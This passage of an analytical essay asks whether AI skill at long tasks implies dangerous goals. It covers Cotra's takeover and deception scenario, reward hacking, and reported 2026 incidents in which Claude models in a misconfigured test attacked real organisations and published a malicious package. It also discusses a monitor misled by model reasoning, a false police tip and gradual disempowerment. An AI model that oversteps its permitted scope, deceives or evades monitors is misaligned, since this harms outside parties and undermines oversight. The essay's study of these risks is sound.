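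Soares admits that the argument so far is close to true by definition. The argument for danger also depends on the claim that a system may pursue a different outcome from the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Soares offers even less support for this claim. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, warmth and admiring friends, and they eventually invented birth control. An AI system with a similar mix of aims, and great skill at overcoming obstacles, might treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles too.

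A longer time horizon is evidence that a system can pursue an outcome persistently. The danger depends on which outcome it pursues, and the time horizon gives almost no information about that.

### Objections and replies

In the discussion under the post, one critic objected that this kind of wanting is too weak to support worries about takeover. A language model asked how to achieve something will suggest a method, and if that fails, it will suggest another. In this sense it already "wants" the outcome, but the user can change what it wants by typing a different request. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test for, and the critic thought Soares had switched from one meaning of "want" to the other.

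The same critic still expected more powerful systems to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many settings probably wants reward, or something that accompanied it during training. This tendency should grow with general competence, so skill at long tasks would have no special importance.

Another objection was that the people and software around a model can provide persistence. A manager can get a six-month project out of employees who care only about doing well this week. Similarly, a person could review an AI system's work every hour and reward whatever looks best for a six-month goal. The system might learn only to please the reviewer within the hour. The reader who raised this accepted that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results, and that this protection could disappear if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement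 learning. Reinforcement learning is now a much larger part of how companies train agents.

A defender of the post answered that a system that gets its wants from its instructions still has wants. Whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question, and the defender hoped that reading models' written reasoning would let them.

The two sides never agreed on a test. One reader gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that people would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. The same reader was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. The second prediction could not be scored because nobody could say how to distinguish a tool from a system with wants.

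A later review of Soares's post accepts that skill at long tasks is linked to wanting things, but denies that this makes disaster inevitable. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh its desire to finish a task. Or it might want things in a way that never makes betraying people attractive. Companies could also keep people involved instead of building systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves, though they would give up a product that many customers want.

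### What training on long episodes rewards

Soares doesn't explain how training would produce unwanted aims. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra gives a more detailed account, using an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning. One attempt at a task is an episode, and training pushes the model to maximise its total reward by the end of the episode:

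R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the number of steps. Cotra's version also allows later rewards to count for less.

The length of an episode affects which habits raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent earns one point per hour, but could instead spend ten hours taking control of extra computers that would double its rate. In an eight-hour episode, trying this would leave it with zero points instead of eight. In a 100-hour episode, it would score 180 instead of 100. The break-even point is 20 hours, so developers who reward only the score in longer episodes also reward the agent for gaining resources. The score is the same whether the agent rents the computers with permission, which is good planning, or steals them.

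Long tasks are also harder to grade. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A manager who sees only the final report on a month of work has a similarly limited view. Ngo and colleagues expect models that understand their graders to cheat mainly when they predict that nobody will notice. Punishing the cheating that people catch could then teach models which kinds go unnoticed.

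Training can also leave a model with the wrong goal even when the grading is accurate. One agent, for example, learned to reach a fixed spot instead of the coin that was usually there. Ngo and colleagues add that making such an agent a better planner might only help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Cotra argues that Alex, a hypothetical AI model, would learn to look safe while people controlled its rewards, and to deceive them when deception brought more reward. Once many copies of Alex were doing research that people no longer understood, seizing control would become the better strategy. Punishing failed attempts might just make Alex more patient. Cotra concludes that a takeover would be more likely than not, assuming that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions. Cotra adopts these assumptions for the sake of argument and does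 not present them as predictions.

Cotra's argument concerns the episodes that developers reward, not how long a task would take a person. Developers could produce two systems with the same 27-hour time horizon, one by rewarding only finished projects and the other by having people judge each hour's work. The argument gives more reason to worry about the first, but METR's measurements wouldn't distinguish them. It would be more useful here to know how long a company's training episodes are and what it rewards.

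### Persistence and erratic errors

Time horizons have grown so much since 2023 that researchers can now look for some of the effects that Soares predicted.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) hypothesizes that long autonomous work depends on persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and measures these abilities with simple artificial tests. Models' scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with their scores on the programming problems in SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results fit Soares's claim that long tasks require overcoming obstacles. However, better models tend to be better at almost everything, which could produce the same correlations, and most SWE-bench problems take a person less than an hour. A model could also be adaptable without having any goals of its own.

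Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They split models' errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* defines incoherence as the fraction of the error that comes from variance. With squared errors, this is

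incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a job takes ten days and a model predicts its length many times:

| Predictions | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 days | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 or 14 days, equally often | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6 or 14 days, equally often | 0 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, and that in several experiments larger models were also more incoherent than smaller ones. They therefore expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

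*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, so this may count less against Soares than it seems to. The difference matters for takeover because a model can carry out a single plan and still score as incoherent. Suppose a model has a fixed hidden aim and sabotages a random 10% of its jobs to avoid attracting attention. If sabotage counts as an error of 1 and honest work as 0, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so the model is 90% incoherent by this measure. A model that always misreads the same word has an incoherence of zero, though it may have no plan.

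A model can also become more incoherent by improving, because if its bias falls proportionally more than its variance, variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error. And Soares's claim is about the long tasks that a system completes, whereas this measure describes its errors. The study is reasonable evidence that models often fail erratically when they work for longer, but much weaker evidence about what a model that succeeds at long tasks is aiming for.

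### Recklessness in cybersecurity tests

The closest real cases to the behaviour Soares described are four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models were supposed to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them, and they attacked real organisations. In each run, a single copy of a model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

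In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package that its target would install. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It searched for a phone number so it could get an address, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

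This is a clear example of an agent looking for resources to get around obstacles, including resources nobody had offered it, but every step served the assigned exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide evidence. These findings support the critics' distinction between trying to finish a task and having wider aims.

The models' own explanations were unreliable. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. It later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the evidence to be real only about 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

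To find out why the model continued, researchers reran parts of the incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed.

| Turns the model had taken since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Much of Mythos 5's persistence seems to have come from its own recent actions, which made it more likely to carry on. An agent determined to finish at any cost would presumably have ignored even a fresh reminder. In other reruns, stronger hints that the target was real made the model much more likely to say so, but no less likely to proceed. An unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

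Some of the persistence came from the setup, as the critics of Soares had suggested it might. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. Another model began attacking outsiders after its practice target shut down. When researchers reran that case and gave the model a permitted way to give up, it did so in every run within four turns of finding the target gone. A test that gives an agent no way to stop can therefore make it look more determined than it is.

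Even so, these were serious cases of misalignment, since nobody intended the models to attack real companies. An agent can cause harm without goals beyond its task, and one with a longer horizon can do more damage before it finishes or gives up.

### Whether training caused it

Anthropic also looked for the cause in training, and found mixed support for Cotra's argument. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% later. If rewarding results had strongly encouraged this habit, it should have become more common. However, training on flawed rewards did lead to other bad behaviour. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit badly designed tasks attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, in 38% of runs. None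 of Anthropic's production models did so.

Rewarding restraint reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic made some tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

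Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, while the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Recklessness therefore doesn't have to increase with ability, though we would expect it to if skill at long tasks were tightly linked to dangerous goals. But 33% is still high, and Mythos 5.1 took these actions only when it said, correctly, that its environment was fake. Its behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse.

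Anthropic's tests also weaken the hope that people can control a model's goals by reading its reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the model's actions and what it had seen, the monitor flagged about half.

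## Loss of control through many short tasks

The Claude models in those incidents pursued a single objective for up to 34 hours. People could also lose control to AI systems that only do tasks a person could finish in half an hour. Safety assessments mostly assume that a system with a short time horizon can't carry out a long scenario, but gradual disempowerment involves no plan. People hand over one small decision after another, and each handover may look sensible.

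### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep economies, states and cultures working in their favour. People act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and institutions also serve people as a side effect of needing them. Firms need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread.

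AI that replaces people weakens both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and households without wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in this situation to oil states, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can therefore give them less attention.

Attempts to fix one institution can weaken people's position in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend more on the state while it needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in either a relative or an absolute sense. In a relative loss, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In an absolute loss, they struggle to meet basic needs.

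Any of this can happen only if AI is cheap, good enough for employers and officials to accept its work, and widely adopted. The ability to complete long tasks is not one of these conditions. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could happen without any single transformative advance and without AI systems seeking power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise lists the competence involved in gradual loss of control as "variable" and describes no single agent or defining event.

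However, the full argument assumes that AI outcompetes people in almost every role, and some roles, such as running a company, include very long tasks. AI that can only do short tasks could therefore disempower people to a large extent, but perhaps not completely.

### Christiano's two failure stories

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the first of its two stories, AI makes society much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, while other goals fall behind. For example, a police force could use trial and error to reduce the number of reported crimes, but discouraging victims from reporting crimes would also lower that number. At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to fix, and they may never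 all agree that things have gone wrong.

In the second story, AI systems seek influence. Such a system has good reason to do well in training, so tests may not distinguish it from one that wants to help. These systems make themselves useful until society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. They then stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

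Task length matters more in the second story. Trial and error works best on short tasks with quick feedback, so the first story can begin with short tasks alone. In the second, the systems have to understand the world well, outwit whoever is looking for them and hold on to power after a collapse. That last task looks like the long, messy work that current agents are bad at.

However, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"*, a page that summarises the debate about the essay, warns against misreading the first story as a description of simple tools. Systems that run companies or draft laws may well do long tasks by the time people can no longer correct them.

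### A lending office

Suppose a bank's lending office receives 240 applications a day (the numbers here are invented) and each decision takes a loan officer 20 minutes. The office needs ten officers, each deciding 24 applications a day. The bank then introduces an AI system in stages.

| Stage | What people do | Human work per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide every application | 80 hours |
| 2 | Check each AI recommendation for two minutes | 8 hours |
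| 3 | Decide only the 5% of applications that the AI marks as uncertain | 4 hours |
| 4 | Read a monthly summary | Almost none |

The AI never has to make a decision that would take a person longer than 20 minutes. Even simple software may be good enough for such decisions. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) reports that relatively simple algorithms could reproduce bank managers' credit ratings with over 95% accuracy, and that the managers' discretion seemed to have shrunk over time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, has language models make one short decision on each loan application, choosing whether to approve it and which of five interest rate tiers to assign.

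In the second stage, a person still approves every decision, but the approval may mean little. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites many studies in which people, including experts, deferred to automated systems and scrutinised decisions less. An officer with two minutes per application would find it especially hard to disagree with the system.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this kind of reliance grows. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser. After each round of advice, it changes to

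(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02 per month, an officer who starts out ignoring the AI follows its advice 65% of the time after a year, and the share eventually levels off at 83%.

Oberman points out that people are free to ignore advice in a single exchange but may not be over a whole relationship. In one worked example, where the adviser earns approval in every round, its best strategy includes building reliance when sessions last 16 rounds but not when they last 15. Limiting such an adviser to short tasks wouldn't remove this incentive, because it comes from the length of the relationship. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove it, but wouldn't undo the effects of earlier advice. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan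 of their own, as a good loan officer might.

By the third stage, the AI also chooses which cases people see. If it wrongly rejects 3% of applicants without marking their cases as uncertain, about 1,800 wrong rejections a year go unreviewed.

The bank's lending policy can also change without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the bank updates the system using missed payments in the first year, because waiting ten years for the final result would be impractical. New businesses often have a difficult first year, so the system gradually stops lending to them. The bank's managers might have rejected that policy if someone had proposed it, but it came about through tens of thousands of 20-minute decisions.

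Longer tasks begin to matter when the bank's managers have to set policy deliberately, deciding how much risk to take, which customers to seek and what to do in a recession. If a new policy takes an experienced person 80 hours of connected work, a system with a 27-hour horizon would produce an acceptable one about 28% of the time on METR's average curve, and probably less often on work this messy. As long as the managers can recognise a bad policy and write a better one, the system's short horizon limits how much authority it can gain.

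But a time horizon measures whether a system succeeds at tasks, and a system can gain authority without succeeding if people accept its work. Managers who have forgotten how lending works might adopt a poor AI-written policy because it reads well. The critical duration for losing control of the office could therefore be as short as 20 minutes, even if writing a good policy takes weeks. The premise about short horizons would still be true in this case, but it would offer no protection, because even weak systems can do 20-minute tasks.

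### A false tip to the police

An incident from July 2026 shows that a very short action can cause trouble outside an AI company. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

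In a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, a Claude model claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A person could have typed the tip in a minute or two.

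This falls far short of disempowerment. The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, nobody relied on it, and nobody gained or lost authority. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal impact. Still, the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, so short or trivial actions aren't necessarily easy to notice.

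Spam like this could contribute to disempowerment through scale. If agents sent thousands of plausible tips, a police force might need AI to sort them. Detectives would then see only what that AI selected, much like the loan officers in the third stage. A single spam message is not evidence that this is happening.

### Whether people could reverse course

One reply is that people can take the work back as long as they do the long-range planning. The bank's managers could notice that the bank no longer lends to new businesses, change the rules and hire more officers. Outsiders could also force them to make these changes. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) suggests that government examiners can fundamentally shape how lenders prevent discrimination, though it warns that priorities may change quickly with a new administration.

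Bringing people back into the decisions wouldn't necessarily improve them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who is warned that a model's prediction is uncertain. The lender may follow the prediction anyway, or may override a favourable one and reject someone who deserved the loan.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition may stop people from reversing course. Firms that insist on strict human oversight could lose business to firms that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Rules that limit AI also reduce its benefits, and the more they reduce them, the stronger the incentive to get around the rules.

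This pressure will vary a lot in strength. If loan officers cost $40 an hour, going back from the third stage to the first would cost the bank about $760,000 a year, or $13 per application. If half the applicants receive loans of $20,000, that is only about 0.13% of the amount lent. A bank could survive such a cost, and a regulator could impose it on all banks. The pressure would be much stronger if customers expected an answer within seconds, or if wages made up most of the business's costs.

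Losing the people who know how to do the work may be a bigger obstacle. The bank would have to find and train nine officers, and if every bank had automated, there would be few experienced ones to hire. Christiano described a much larger case on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no alternative, and the AI workers could stop them from undoing the change. But AI would also be doing the planning by then, so his example doesn't show that people would be unable to undo the change while AI could do only short tasks.

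### Critics of the disempowerment argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, accepts that AI could disempower most people but doubts that it would disempower everyone. People who own capital would still receive income after wages disappeared, and well-aligned AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The few people running the leading states and companies would also have strong reasons to coordinate before they lost control. The critique therefore considers it about a tenth as likely that everyone loses power even though alignment is solved as that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe or a few people gain extreme power.

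In the discussion under the critique, Kulveit replied that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, and that owning something in name may bring little control. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Kulveit expects AI systems to serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge, who would end up approving whatever the AI proposed. Another reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others.

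The lending example partly supports the critique. Applicants and loan officers lose influence early, but the bank's owners keep their profits and can replace the managers. The owners lose control only if they can no longer tell what the system is doing or find anyone to replace it.

The critique also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since well-aligned systems might make better ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. In the lending office, an AI that faithfully followed the bank's aims and honestly explained its decisions might give the managers more influence over lending than ten inconsistent officers did.

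A further objection is that a slow process gives people time to respond, and AI could help them understand what is happening. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios mostly omit this response. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. Countries with different laws and politics may also adopt AI at different speeds, so people in one country could learn from another's mistakes.

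People can resist losing influence only if they notice it, and a time horizon doesn't measure that loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. In a lending office, it would help to record how often officers overturn the AI's recommendations and to test regularly whether staff could still decide a day's applications without it.
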